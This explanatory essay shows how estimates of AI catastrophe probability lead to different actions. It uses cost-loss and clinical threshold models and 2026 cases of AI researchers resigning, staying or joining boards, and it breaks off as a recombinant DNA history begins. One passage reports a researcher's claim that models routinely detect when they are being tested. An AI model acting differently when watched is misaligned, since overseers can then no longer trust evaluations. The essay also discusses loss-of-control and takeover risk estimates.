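# How one estimate of AI catastrophe can justify different actions by regulators, researchers and citizens

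## How a probability becomes a reason to act

Many people who work on artificial intelligence (AI) think it could cause human extinction or a catastrophe of comparable size, and some of them put a probability on it. This figure, commonly called p(doom), is a subjective probability, a number that expresses how strongly someone expects an event, given what they know. Of three people who give the same figure, one might leave a job at an AI company, another might keep theirs, and the third, a voter, might do nothing. Some of this variation comes from inconsistency or self-interest, but much of it is reasonable, because what a person should do about a 10% risk also depends on how far they can change the risk, what they can find out about it, whether they can undo what they do, and who can hold them to account. Weather forecasters and doctors have long had tools for this kind of problem, and those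 tools apply to AI, though imperfectly.

### What the number refers to

Someone who gives an event a subjective probability of 10% expects it about as strongly as drawing the one red ball from a bag of ten. Forecasters can check such numbers when events recur. If it rains on roughly a tenth of the days for which they gave a 10% chance, the forecasts are sound. Nobody can check a p(doom) this way, since extinction happens at most once and would leave no one to check the forecast. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel-winning AI pioneer, puts the figure between 10% and 20%, but Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, quotes him as saying that anyone who offers one is "really just making a wild guess". Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that no data support the statistic.

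People who decline to put a number on the risk still have to decide how to act. A government that rejects a precaution, for example, has acted as if the risk were too small to justify it, even if no official wrote down a percentage.

A more practical problem is that the published figures describe different events over different periods. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads the alignment science team at the AI company Anthropic, wrote that the chance of AI killing all humans was ">10% within the next decade". Shendruk quotes the sentence but a few lines later restates it as a greater than 10% chance "by 2030". If the risk is the same every year, 10% over ten years comes to only about 4% by the end of 2030, so the mistaken restatement more than doubles the estimate for that period. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has spoken of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly",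 according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), which could include many outcomes short of extinction. Hinton's range, in the same article, is for extinction but has no end date. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance of extinction at at least 10%, also with no end date, according to the summary of The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

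Some statements are also conditional. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who joined OpenAI's board that September, expects humans to lose control permanently if someone builds superintelligence "without more robust alignment". He put no number on it, Axios reported. Alex Turner, formerly of DeepMind, gave a one in three chance that AI kills humanity within ten years and added, "It depends on what we do next" (EconoTimes, *Alex Turner Puts AI's 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity*, 2026). A p(doom) that assumes a vigorous response will be lower than one that assumes none, and someone deciding whether to act needs to know the probability if they don't.

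Surveys at least ask everyone about the same event. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) polls AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments). Its ninth wave ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defines the event as an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. If AI progress is slow, and AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant, the median expert puts the chance at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If progress is rapid, and AI can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks, the figures are 1%, 5% and 10%. So "10%" can be the median expert's estimate, assuming rapid progress, of the chance by 2100 of a catastrophe most people might survive, or Hubinger's lower bound on the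 chance that everyone dies within ten years.

In the best-known older survey, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) questioned 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. Between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. When asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", with no deadline, respondents gave a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, so a minority must have given very high numbers. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the median was about the same for other wordings, except for one where it was 10%. Answers depend more on who is asked than on the wording. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on a survey that put nearly the same question to people who had chosen to attend a talk on the subject at Harvard. Their median answer before the talk was in the 40–60%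 band.

"Catastrophe" can also mean something far smaller. *Prioritizing Risks from AI*, a study that polled 272 experts in successive rounds, defines it as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or intangible damage on the scale of a civilization. That definition includes both a very expensive software failure and extinction. The experts thought 18 of 24 AI risks each had a better than 10% chance of reaching that level within five years if companies and governments carried on as they were.

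A newer survey asked about policy, and more than half of the AI researchers questioned favour slowing or stopping frontier development, according to Sandle (2026) in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*. People with very different estimates of the probability of catastrophe could hold that view.

### The cost-loss rule

Meteorologists have a simple way to get from a probability to an action, which Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, set out for users of European weather forecasts. Take a regional governor who must decide whether to evacuate a coastal city ahead of a possible hurricane. Evacuation costs C whether or not the storm arrives. Staying put costs nothing if the storm misses and L if it hits. If the probability of a hit is p, the expected loss from staying, meaning the average over many such occasions, is p × L. The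 governor should therefore evacuate when

p × L > C, or, dividing by L, when p > C/L.

The ratio C/L is the governor's decision threshold. If evacuation costs a tenth of what the storm would destroy, the threshold is 10%.

This alone can give people who agree on a forecast reason to act differently. Suppose two governors both accept a 15% chance that a storm will hit. The governor whose evacuation would cost 5% of the potential loss should order it, while the one whose evacuation would cost 20% should not.

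The rule has requirements that are hard to meet for AI. L must be in the same units as C, and Palmer and Richardson accept that this means putting a figure on human suffering. The average must also be a sensible guide. It is for a governor who sees storms every few years, but less obviously so for an event that can happen only once, and some people conclude that extinction calls for a lower threshold than C/L. Finally, p and L must describe the same event. Someone who takes LEAP's 10% estimate for a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, and multiplies it by the loss of all humanity, may overstate the expected harm nearly tenfold.

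### Actions that remove part of the risk

Evacuation, in the textbook case, prevents the whole loss. Very little that anyone can do about AI is like that. Let e stand for effectiveness, the share of the risk that an action removes. Someone who acts now pays C and still faces the remaining risk, so the expected cost of acting is C + (1 − e) × p × L. The expected cost of doing nothing is p × L, as before. Acting is better when

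p × e × L > C, which puts the threshold at p > C/(e × L).

Suppose the cost of a precaution, C, is a tenth of the loss from the disaster, L. If the precaution removes half the risk, it is worth taking only when the probability of disaster is above 20%. If it removes a twentieth of the risk, the threshold is 200%, so it would not be worth taking even if the disaster were certain.

Medicine uses the same formula. In *The threshold model revisited*, Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) calculate the probability of disease above which a treatment is worth taking. They divide the treatment's harm by the harm it prevents, which is the harm of the untreated disease times the share the treatment removes. Suppose a disease disables 20 in 100 untreated patients, a drug halves that number, and the drug itself disables 1 in 100. The drug is worth taking when the probability of having the disease is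 above 0.01/(0.5 × 0.2), or 10%. Djulbegovic and colleagues also add a weight for the patient's values. A patient who minds the drug's harm twice as much as the disease's has a threshold of 20%, and may refuse the drug at a 15% probability of disease, while another patient with the same test results accepts it.

Effectiveness also explains why the comparison people most often make with p(doom), a plane that might crash, is a poor guide to what one person should do on hearing the number. Axios rightly observes that almost nobody would accept a 10% risk from a plane. But a passenger who hears that figure at the gate can remove all of their own risk by declining to board, and loses only the price of a ticket. For that passenger e is 1 and C is small, so even a 0.1% chance of a crash would be reason enough not to fly. A person who hears the same figure about AI cannot opt out of the risk. The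 comparison is still a good argument that 10% is too much risk for a society to accept.

### When to find out more first

The governor could also wait for a better forecast, just as a doctor can order a test. Palmer and Richardson start from the meteorologist Allan Murphy's remark that "forecasts possess no intrinsic value". They acquire value by changing what people do. Palmer and Richardson compared two kinds of rain forecast for Europe in the summer of 2014. One kind, a single yes-or-no forecast, was useless to people whose precautions were very cheap or very expensive relative to the loss. They did better by using how often it usually rains to decide whether to take precautions always or never.

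*The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) turned the idea into two thresholds. Below the testing threshold, the disease is so unlikely that the doctor should neither test nor treat. Above the test-treatment threshold, it is so likely that the doctor should treat without testing. A test is worth its price and risks only between the two thresholds, where the result could change the treatment.

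A made-up example shows where the thresholds come from. Suppose a fully effective precaution costs 10 and prevents a loss of 100, and a test costs 1. The test is right nine times in ten, whether or not the danger is real, and whoever runs it takes the precaution only if the result is positive. If the danger is real, the tester spends 10 on the precaution nine times in ten and loses 100 the other time, for an average of 19. If it is not real, a false alarm one time in ten adds an average cost of 1. If p is the probability that the danger is real, the expected cost of testing first, including the test itself, is 1 + 19p + (1 − p), or 2 + 18p. Doing nothing has an expected cost of 100p, and acting at once costs 10. Testing therefore has the lowest expected cost when p is between about 2.4% and 44%. If the test costs 5 instead of 1, that range narrows to between about 7% and 22%. If it costs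 more than 7.2, testing is never the best choice, and it makes sense to decide whether to act based on one's existing estimate of p.

An evaluation of an AI model is a test in this sense. If a developer would release the model whatever the result, the evaluation has no value for that decision, although it might still help someone else decide. Unlike most blood tests, an evaluation may also take months during which the danger grows, and that added danger reduces the value of waiting for the result.

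### Where the four factors enter

Leverage, written e in the rule, is how much an actor's action changes the probability or size of the harm, compared with what would happen without it. A researcher who turns down a job that an equally able person takes a week later has changed almost nothing, however dangerous the job. If an action moves the probability from p to p′ and the loss from L to L′, its benefit is pL − p′L′, and e is that benefit as a share of pL. An action can also raise the risk. A safety team may help its company build stronger models sooner, and a national ban may send the work to a less careful country. When an action raises the risk, e is negative, and the action isn't worth taking even if it requires no money or effort.

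Information access, meaning what an actor can observe or verify before deciding, affects p and the actor's estimate of e. It also determines how much tests cost and how accurate they are. Suppose, using the same made-up numbers, that a frontier AI developer (a company that trains the most capable models) and a regulator agree on a probability of 5%. The developer can test the model on its own computers at a cost of 1, while the regulator must find staff and negotiate access, which brings its cost to 5. At 5%, the developer should test, but the regulator should neither test nor act, because its testing threshold is about 7%. Cheaper access would change the regulator's best course even if everyone's p(doom) stayed the same.

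Reversibility is how fully and easily someone can later undo an action, or a failure to act. It mostly affects C. If everyone can resume afterwards, a three-month pause in training forgoes three months of whatever benefits AI would have brought. The loss is greater if the pause breaks up a research group or gives a rival the lead. The forgone benefits could be large. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that forecasters on the LEAP panel expect rapid progress to bring over a million fewer deaths from diseases that medicine cannot now eradicate and a ten-year rise in life expectancy. Reversibility also affects L, because a harm that people can repair has a smaller L than one they can't, and extinction is the limiting case. Keeping a choice open until more is known also has value, called option value.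 The US government gave up some of it in 1976 when it committed early to vaccinating the country against swine flu.

Accountability concerns who can demand reasons from an actor and impose consequences for the decision. It has no letter of its own, but part of it can be included in the actor's own C. An official who expects blame for a needless evacuation, but none for an unlucky failure to evacuate, faces a higher C than the public does and will act too late. An official who expects the opposite will act too early. Accountability also helps determine whose losses an actor counts in L, since a legislature answers to its voters and a company's board largely to its shareholders.

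A larger expected benefit doesn't by itself entitle someone to act. A researcher may base their own career on a hunch, but a legislature that restricts other people's work owes them reasons they can examine, and "our members feel it is about 10%" is a weak reason. American lawmakers faced this difficulty when they wrote rules for frontier AI without an agreed probability. The people who bear the risk are also often not the ones who decide about it. The experts in *Prioritizing Risks from AI* rated AI users and other affected people as the most vulnerable, and gave most of the responsibility for reducing the risks to developers and those who govern them.

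### One probability, three actors

In a country of 340 million people, roughly the population of the United States, if each life is valued at $10 million, the loss from everyone's death, L, is $3,400 trillion. If the probability p that AI kills all of them within some fixed period is 10%, the expected loss, p × L, is $340 trillion. A legislature, a researcher and a citizen all accept these figures. The legislature is considering a law, the researcher a change of job, and the citizen a letter to a representative.

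The social benefit of an action is the gain to everyone, including the person who acts. The private benefit is the gain to that person alone. Here, that gain is the reduction in their own chance of dying, valued at the same $10 million.

| Actor | Share of the risk removed (assumed) | Social benefit | Private benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature | one tenth | $34 trillion | $100,000 for each member |
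| Researcher | 1 part in 100,000 | $3.4 billion | $10 |
| Citizen | 1 part in a billion | $340,000 | a tenth of a cent |

In the researcher's row, the action removes 1/100,000 of a 10% risk, which lowers each person's chance of dying by one in a million. Across 340 million people, that is 340 expected lives saved, worth $3.4 billion at $10 million per life. Counting only the researcher's own life, the benefit is worth $10.

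If the new job pays $100,000 less, taking it is a heavy loss for the researcher personally, but society gains about 34,000 times what the researcher gives up. The citizen's letter takes perhaps an hour. Nobody would write it for a personal benefit of a tenth of a cent, but anyone who gives weight to their neighbours' lives has a strong reason to. A citizen who doesn't write may therefore accept the 10% estimate but count only their own life, while the legislature counts 340 million.

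Every e in the table is an assumption. Nobody has measured how much of the risk a law or a career removes, and the chance that one letter changes a decision could be far from one in a billion. If the researcher's true figure were 1 part in 10 billion, the social benefit would fall from $3.4 billion to $34,000 and no longer cover the lost salary. Each action might also add to the risk. If the researcher has a 60% chance of removing 1 part in 100,000 and a 40% chance of adding as much, the expected benefit drops to $680 million. It is zero at even odds, and if the 60% and 40% are swapped, the move does $680 million of expected harm.

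The dollar figures are also questionable. The $3,400 trillion figure is roughly a hundred times what the United States produces in a year, so no country could pay it. A value of $10 million per life reasonably summarizes what people will give up to avoid small risks, but nobody knows how to apply it to the death of a whole population. This problem doesn't affect the ratios between the rows, because the same L appears in each.

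*How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (Gowers, 2026) includes a real attempt at such a sum. The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, who moved into AI safety after winning a Fields Medal in 2026, wants other mathematicians to join him. If they could cut the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, the expected saving would be over eight million lives worldwide. On a 10% risk, that is an e of one in a hundred, a thousand times the table's figure for one researcher, though Tsimerman has a whole discipline in mind. The argument does not show that mathematicians can achieve this reduction. Gowers writes that Tsimerman readily admits a treaty to slow AI development would probably do far more, which is a claim about leverage and does not change p.

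### Does a precise p(doom) matter?

Some people who think about priorities in AI safety argue that once p(doom) passes about 1%, refining the estimate is a waste of effort. They think no other danger, including nuclear war and pandemics, has as much as a 1% chance of ending civilization for good, so AI would be the top priority at either 1% or 50%. The list of useful projects would also be much the same. A 1% chance of extinction should be enough to make any company or government very careful.

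The cost-loss rule supports this in many cases. For the researcher who would give up $100,000, the move is worth it at any p above about 0.0003%, given the assumed e, if they count the benefit to everyone, but it is not worth it even if catastrophe is certain when they count only their own benefit. Raising p(doom) from 2% to 40% changes neither answer. The same is true for the citizen and the letter.

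Disagreement about p affects the decision when the threshold falls within the range of people's estimates, which happens with expensive public measures. If the legislature's law costs $1 trillion, it is justified at any p above about 0.3%. If it costs $34 trillion, roughly a year of national output, the threshold is 10%, so members who believe p is 3% should vote against it and members who believe p is 30% should vote for it.

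Critics of the argument point out that some estimates are below 1%. LEAP's median expert is below it for 2030 if progress is slow, and people who say "1%" may mean the risk over the next ten years or the next eighty. Those who divide money between causes need the size of each risk to set budgets, and one of them would rather have a credible estimate than billions of dollars of risk reduction. Others reply that the useful number is how far an action can change p(doom). Going from 99% to 90% and going from 10% to 1% both add nine points to the chance of survival, so anyone who knows the change in points doesn't need the starting level. That is correct, but people seldom know the change in points. They are more likely to have a rough idea of the share of the risk a measure would remove, and they need the starting level to convert that share into points.

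The critics' strongest case involves a choice between two dangers. Suppose that slowing down would remove a fifth of the risk that a careful developer loses control of its AI, but would add two percentage points to the risk of an equally bad outcome caused by a reckless rival. If the first risk is 5%, the slowdown removes one point and adds two, which leaves the country worse off. If the first risk is 20%, the slowdown removes four points and adds two, which leaves the country better off. The break-even point is 10%, so a government that cannot tell 5% from 20% does not know whether slowing down makes its people safer.

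## September 2026: researchers who shared a fear of extinction and chose differently

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher at Anthropic, announced on X that he had resigned. He had worked for three years on pretraining, the stage in which an AI model learns general abilities from text, first at OpenAI and for the last four months at Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Coxon thought OpenAI's staff had not grasped the stakes for civilization. He wrote that Anthropic's staff had grasped them but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted no rival to be as careful. Coxon was leaving the industry, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

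Leaving Anthropic cost Coxon money. Employees there have to stay six months before they can keep any of their shares, and he told Axios' *Scoop* that he left two months short of that. He still holds shares in OpenAI.

Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people want them to), replied the same evening that Coxon was correct. His reply, which Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces, is the source of the estimate of more than 10% quoted earlier. Hubinger stayed in his job, though he also wrote in the post that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people.

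So did Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic. In a thread posted in a personal capacity, Marks wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, perhaps within a few years, and that the most senior employees tend to be the most worried. Marks said they continue partly for commercial reasons and partly because they think less responsible developers would otherwise build the technology first.

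In September 2026, Paul Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit and the committee that oversees safety and security at the company. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He joined because he thought OpenAI could reduce that risk significantly if it rose to the occasion.

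### Who gave a number

| Person | Estimate in September 2026 | Event and period | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon | None | Extinction by the end of the decade, as something AI developers believe possible | Left the industry |
| Hubinger | More than 10% | AI kills all humans within ten years | Stayed and spoke |
| Marks | None | Extinction or a similarly bad outcome, possibly within a few years | Stayed and spoke |
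| Christiano | 4% and 15% | Catastrophic, irreversible loss of control within one year and within three | Joined OpenAI's board |

The researcher who left gave no probability. Christiano gave two figures in a footnote and called them a rough way of conveying how big he thinks the problem is. His warning about superintelligence, which Axios quoted, was separate and included no number.

Christiano's 15% over three years averages about 5% a year, while Hubinger's lower bound of 10% over ten years averages about 1% a year. But the two estimates are for different events. Christiano wrote that most people "could die" if humanity lost control of superintelligence, while Hubinger's figure is for everyone dying.

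So these four people did not strictly agree on a probability, but they all believed that the danger is large and near. For a choice of job, that is probably enough agreement, since every figure given here is far above the threshold for the researcher in the earlier example. Their different choices need another explanation.

### The case for each choice

Marks gives the simplest reason to stay, the hope that safety research will make extinction less likely. Much of that research needs the newest models, which the companies have. Christiano's reasons are that a company can improve its safeguards, slow down, share evidence about the risk and work towards common standards without waiting for a government. A director on the safety committee can press for each of these. But he thinks reducing the risk to an acceptable level would also take national and international coordination.

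People who worry about AI have argued for years about whether to work at AI companies. Those who oppose quitting in protest say that it removes the wrong people. If 200 of a company's 1,000 researchers fear extinction and all of them resign, the company loses a fifth of its research capacity until it can hire, and nearly all of its internal critics for much longer. Some well-known people with these worries have joined AI companies. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) announced that he was leaving a grant-making foundation after almost seven years to help design the character of Anthropic's model, Claude. His work at the foundation had included long reports on how AI might seek power.

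Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors. His case for leaving rested on what he feared would come next: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." He also said that models now routinely detect when they are being tested, which makes their behaviour in tests a weaker guide to their behaviour elsewhere. If competition determines how fast a company moves, a good safety team may make the project look more responsible without making it much safer.

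He also challenged the premise of the race. The fear of OpenAI and China that justifies pushing ahead sometimes seemed excessive to him. If these rivals are less reckless than Anthropic's staff believe, beating them protects the world less than the staff think.

Hubinger and Marks tried to warn the public while keeping the benefits of staying. A current employee is in some ways a better witness than someone who has left, because they have up-to-date knowledge of the work and no departure to justify. The blogger paddo (2026) argues in *I Agree With Jacob* that Coxon's warning spread mainly because people still inside the companies confirmed it. Hubinger and Marks spoke at an awkward time for their employer, which was preparing to sell shares to the public.

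One obvious weakness of this position is that saying your employer may help to kill everyone, then going to work the next morning, may lead the public to conclude that the danger can't be so serious. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects and thinks complete extinction is too unlikely to be worth discussing, also says that the atmosphere at the leading companies, especially Anthropic, distorts the forecasts of people who work there. If he is right, the agreement of several colleagues with Coxon is good evidence of what people at Anthropic believe but much weaker evidence about the risk itself, because they did not form their views independently.

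### Whether one person's presence helps

The arguments for staying and leaving both turn on leverage. Let s be the share of the risk that a person removes by staying and doing safety work, and a the share that they add by helping the company build powerful AI sooner. Both are relative to what would happen if the person quietly left. With p for the probability of catastrophe and L for the loss, as before, the expected benefit of staying is

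p × (s − a) × L.

If the loss is $3,400 trillion, as in the earlier example, p is 10%, s is 3 parts in 100,000 and a is 1 part in 100,000, staying is worth $6.8 billion to society. If p is 30%, staying is worth $20.4 billion. If s and a trade places, staying does $6.8 billion of expected harm at 10% and $20.4 billion at 30%. A higher p makes the decision matter more, but it doesn't change which choice is better if s and a stay the same.

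Much of the September split follows from these people's jobs. Hubinger and Marks do safety research, whereas Coxon worked on making models more capable. His s was therefore probably close to zero, and even a small a would make staying negative on balance. *Anthropic's Jacob Coxon quits and calls Code Red* (2026), a post on the blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World, asked whether he would have done more good by raising his concerns from within. He might have, if he could have changed the company's decisions or moved to a safety team, but someone four months into a job rarely has much say.

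A safety job doesn't guarantee that a researcher does more good than harm, either. A model that follows instructions more reliably is safer in some respects and also easier to sell. Whether or not they want to, respected safety researchers help a company recruit staff and reassure regulators.

#### If someone else would do the job

Whether a researcher reduces risk by leaving can depend on whether they would be replaced. Suppose a pretraining researcher's work adds 5 units of risk and their caution in the office removes 1. If nobody would fill the vacancy, the company is 4 units safer without them. But if a new hire would do 90% of the same work and show no caution, the researcher's departure avoids only half a unit of added risk and loses the 1-unit reduction from their caution, so it is better for them to stay.

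This is the respectable form of "it's happening anyway", which Coxon asked his fellow researchers to reject. It holds for one person acting alone. A company can replace one pretraining researcher in a few weeks, but it could not replace 300 who left together, and each of the 300 might stay because a single departure would change so little. Coxon asked researchers to "call for different conditions", which they would do as a group. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, Christiano said in November that a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on one. He also admitted that few people share his view that they should.

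#### When a higher p comes with a different s

The formula treats p and s as separate, but whatever makes someone raise p may also change s. A researcher who goes from 10% to 50% because alignment has turned out to be much harder than expected should also expect their own work to achieve less. If s falls from 3 parts in 100,000 to 0.5 while a stays at 1, leaving becomes the better choice. A researcher who raises p by the same amount because the company is neglecting easy precautions should expect their work to achieve more, which favors staying, since one careful person could fix more. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence is consistent with either reason for raising p.

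In November, Christiano, who was still on OpenAI's board but speaking as a private citizen, said the risk of an AI takeover over the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly more than 10% if developers raced ahead without precautions. If a takeover is the same event as the loss of control in his September footnote, his estimate for the coming year had more than doubled in about ten weeks.

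He did have new advice for the companies, which was to stop improving their training algorithms for now. According to Constantin's report of his reasoning, unsophisticated intruders had recently got into the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to take most of the companies' work on algorithms. If the companies later slowed down for safety, an adversary could steal that work and race ahead. Fixing the security would take months, perhaps as long as a year. He is arguing that work on algorithms has a larger value of a than the people doing it realize, because their employer won't be the only one to benefit from it. The argument would still be good if p were 4%.

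### Duties that do not depend on the sum

Some people would refuse the work even if they were sure that s was larger than a. The philosopher Bernard Williams gave an example in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973). George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons, is offered a job in a laboratory that develops them. If he declines, the job will go to someone who would pursue the research with more zeal. If only consequences mattered, George should accept. Williams thought this left out the special responsibility each of us has for what we do, beyond our responsibility for what others do.

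Coxon made an objection of this kind when he wrote of "gambling with our lives". The companies are exposing people to a risk they never accepted, and someone can refuse to take part even if refusing saves nobody. He also wrote, as quoted by paddo, that the final step towards superintelligence "should not be launched from a private company's Slack". That complaint is about who has the right to decide, so a lower risk would not answer it.

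Anyone who takes this view has to say what counts as participation. Training the models plainly does. It is much less clear whether testing them for dangerous behaviour or sitting on a committee that can delay them should count, and a rule that forbade both would leave the companies with no internal check. Other duties favour staying. A person who helped to create a danger may owe the world some help in containing it, and Hubinger and Marks could meet the duty to warn people without resigning.

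### What a public exit is worth

The formula compares staying with leaving quietly, but Coxon left publicly. A public exit also affects the risk, possibly more than the person's work would have. If a public exit removes a share x of the risk, staying is better only when s − a is greater than x.

The record before September suggested that x was small. Fortune (2026) counts Coxon's resignation as at least the fifth notable safety-motivated departure or mass statement from the leading AI companies since 2023. According to paddo, Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in 2024 drew 6 million views and Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million, while Coxon's first post drew 169 million within five days. Coxon had arranged coverage by giving the Wall Street Journal an exclusive, but Interconnects argues that nobody, including Coxon, knew how far the story would spread. A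 hacking incident involving OpenAI's models and a series of mathematical breakthroughs had already made the public more receptive, so a researcher who resigns next month may not get as much attention.

Attention does not necessarily lower the risk, and x could even be negative. Lambert believes that Coxon acted sincerely but that the episode was very bad for the field. He expects people who want faster development to dismiss all safety concerns as delusion, and he thinks it has become harder to take AI's other dangers seriously without also predicting extinction.

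Public resignation is also hard to reverse, because someone who has denounced the company on X can't easily go back. Staying has some option value, since the person can still resign next month, knowing more. That value shrinks if the danger is growing quickly, or if the person keeps finding reasons to wait until the next block of shares vests.

#### Forfeited equity as evidence

Coxon's forfeited shares are good evidence that he wasn't talking about extinction to make the technology sound powerful before a share sale, as many people suspected of such warnings. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Axios. The same words would have been less convincing if he had waited two months. He still had a stake in OpenAI, but that doesn't weaken this evidence much, since he accused OpenAI of irresponsibility too, which could only hurt the value of that stake.

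The sacrifice shows that he meant what he said, but not that he was right, since people have given up much more for false beliefs. Keeping one's shares doesn't show insincerity either. Drake Thomas of Anthropic wrote that he would "burn my equity to the ground in a heartbeat" for a 1% better chance of survival. Zeteo asked whether he and his colleagues would do so once Anthropic's share sale made them rich. But nobody is offering Thomas that exchange. Giving up his shares would gain him only credibility and leave the risk unchanged.

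#### Testimony without details

Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, complained that Coxon had given the public and regulators nothing to act on. Coxon named no project that someone could shut down, published no emails or screenshots, and described no occasion when managers ignored a warning. Forlini quoted two other journalists who agreed. Taylor Lorenz predicted that such general claims would spread fear and lead to "terrible policy", and Ian Krietzberg said that Coxon was not really blowing the whistle, because he had revealed no private information about either company.

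The complaint fairly describes most of the thread, but Forlini overstates it in writing that Coxon suggested no legislation. In his sixth post, Coxon wrote that the remedy might require "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities", which is a policy, though a vague one. He may also have had no misconduct to document. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic cut corners on safety, and he objected to a race that anyone can observe from outside.

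Forlini also offers the best reply to the complaint. By saying so little that needed proof, Coxon may have made it easier for others to speak, since they could confirm a general worry without producing documents. Several did within two days. Anna Wang, who had moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic, called the worry common among her peers. Alex Turner, who had left DeepMind in June, wrote that many researchers believe they are building something that could kill everyone. These posts give outsiders useful information about what insiders think, but a regulator deciding whether to stop a particular training run needs the company's test results for that model, which none of the posts included. Christiano told the public to judge OpenAI, and every other developer, by "externally verifiable behavior and results". Statements of belief, including his own, don't meet that standard.

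### What insiders are free to pass on

A month later, on October 9, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press gives both accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI says an investigation found that the three had broken its rules on sensitive information, and that the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak says the stated problem was the manner of communicating with METR, an outside organization that evaluates AI models, and that talking to METR was part of the job. The three also wrote that OpenAI's messages about the dismissals may have made colleagues afraid to disagree openly about safety.

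Outsiders can't easily tell who is right, because the evidence that would settle it is probably confidential too. Either way, employees have good reason to be careful with details. Hubinger could tell millions of people that his employer had no plan for superintelligence and keep his job, but the specific evidence Forlini wanted is the kind that company rules protect. People who stay and speak will therefore tend to offer opinions, and outsiders will keep complaining that they are vague.

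California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI in force since January 2026, bars developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. Developers also may not use contracts to prevent such reports. The law's threshold for "catastrophic" is far below extinction, at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe the danger exists, but not proof. The largest developers must also give these employees a way to report anonymously inside the company.

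SB 53 protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, which would probably have excluded a pretraining researcher like Coxon. California's general whistleblower law covers all employees, but mainly for reports that someone has broken the law, and Coxon accused neither company of that. SB 53 also limits who may receive the report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with authority over the employee or the power to investigate. The list doesn't include journalists or outside evaluators such as METR. A safety researcher who had the emails and screenshots Forlini asked for could take them to the attorney general with the law's protection, but could not count on that protection after posting them on X.

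## Recombinant DNA, 1973–1977: scientists pause, then a city decides

Coxon wanted AI researchers to jointly call for different conditions. Molecular biologists did something similar in 1974, when they agreed to put off some of the most exciting experiments in their field because nobody knew how dangerous the experiments were. This is probably the best-known case of self-regulation in science, in which researchers limit their own work without being legally required to. Two years later, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), decided not to leave the same uncertain hazard to the scientists.

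### A hazard nobody could measure

Recombinant DNA is DNA that combines pieces from different sources. By 1974 biologists could cut DNA at particular points with enzymes. One of these enzymes left "sticky" ends that attached to any other DNA cut the same way. Biologists could splice a toad gene into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria carry, and put the plasmid into the bacterium *Escherichia coli*. Each time the bacterium divided, it copied the toad gene too.

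Much of the worry was about the bacterium *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut and swaps genes with other bacteria, including some that cause disease. If a researcher swallowed a few cells that carried a new gene for antibiotic resistance, or a piece of a tumour virus, the gene might spread to bacteria that infect people, and nobody could remove those bacteria once they had multiplied outside the laboratory.

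Biologists had no sound way to put a probability on this risk. They had no accidents to count, and they knew little about how long laboratory strains survive outside the lab and even less about whether the added DNA would help or weaken them. Donald Fredrickson directed the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), a major funder of the work, from 1975 to 1981. In *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991), he points out that answering these questions would require the experiments people feared.

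Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was the first to hold back, and he did so alone. In 1971 he was planning to combine bacterial genes with DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Robert Pollack, a younger microbiologist, telephoned him to object to putting such a hybrid into a bacterium that grows in people. Berg asked other scientists what they thought and postponed that part of the experiment.

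### Two letters and a pause

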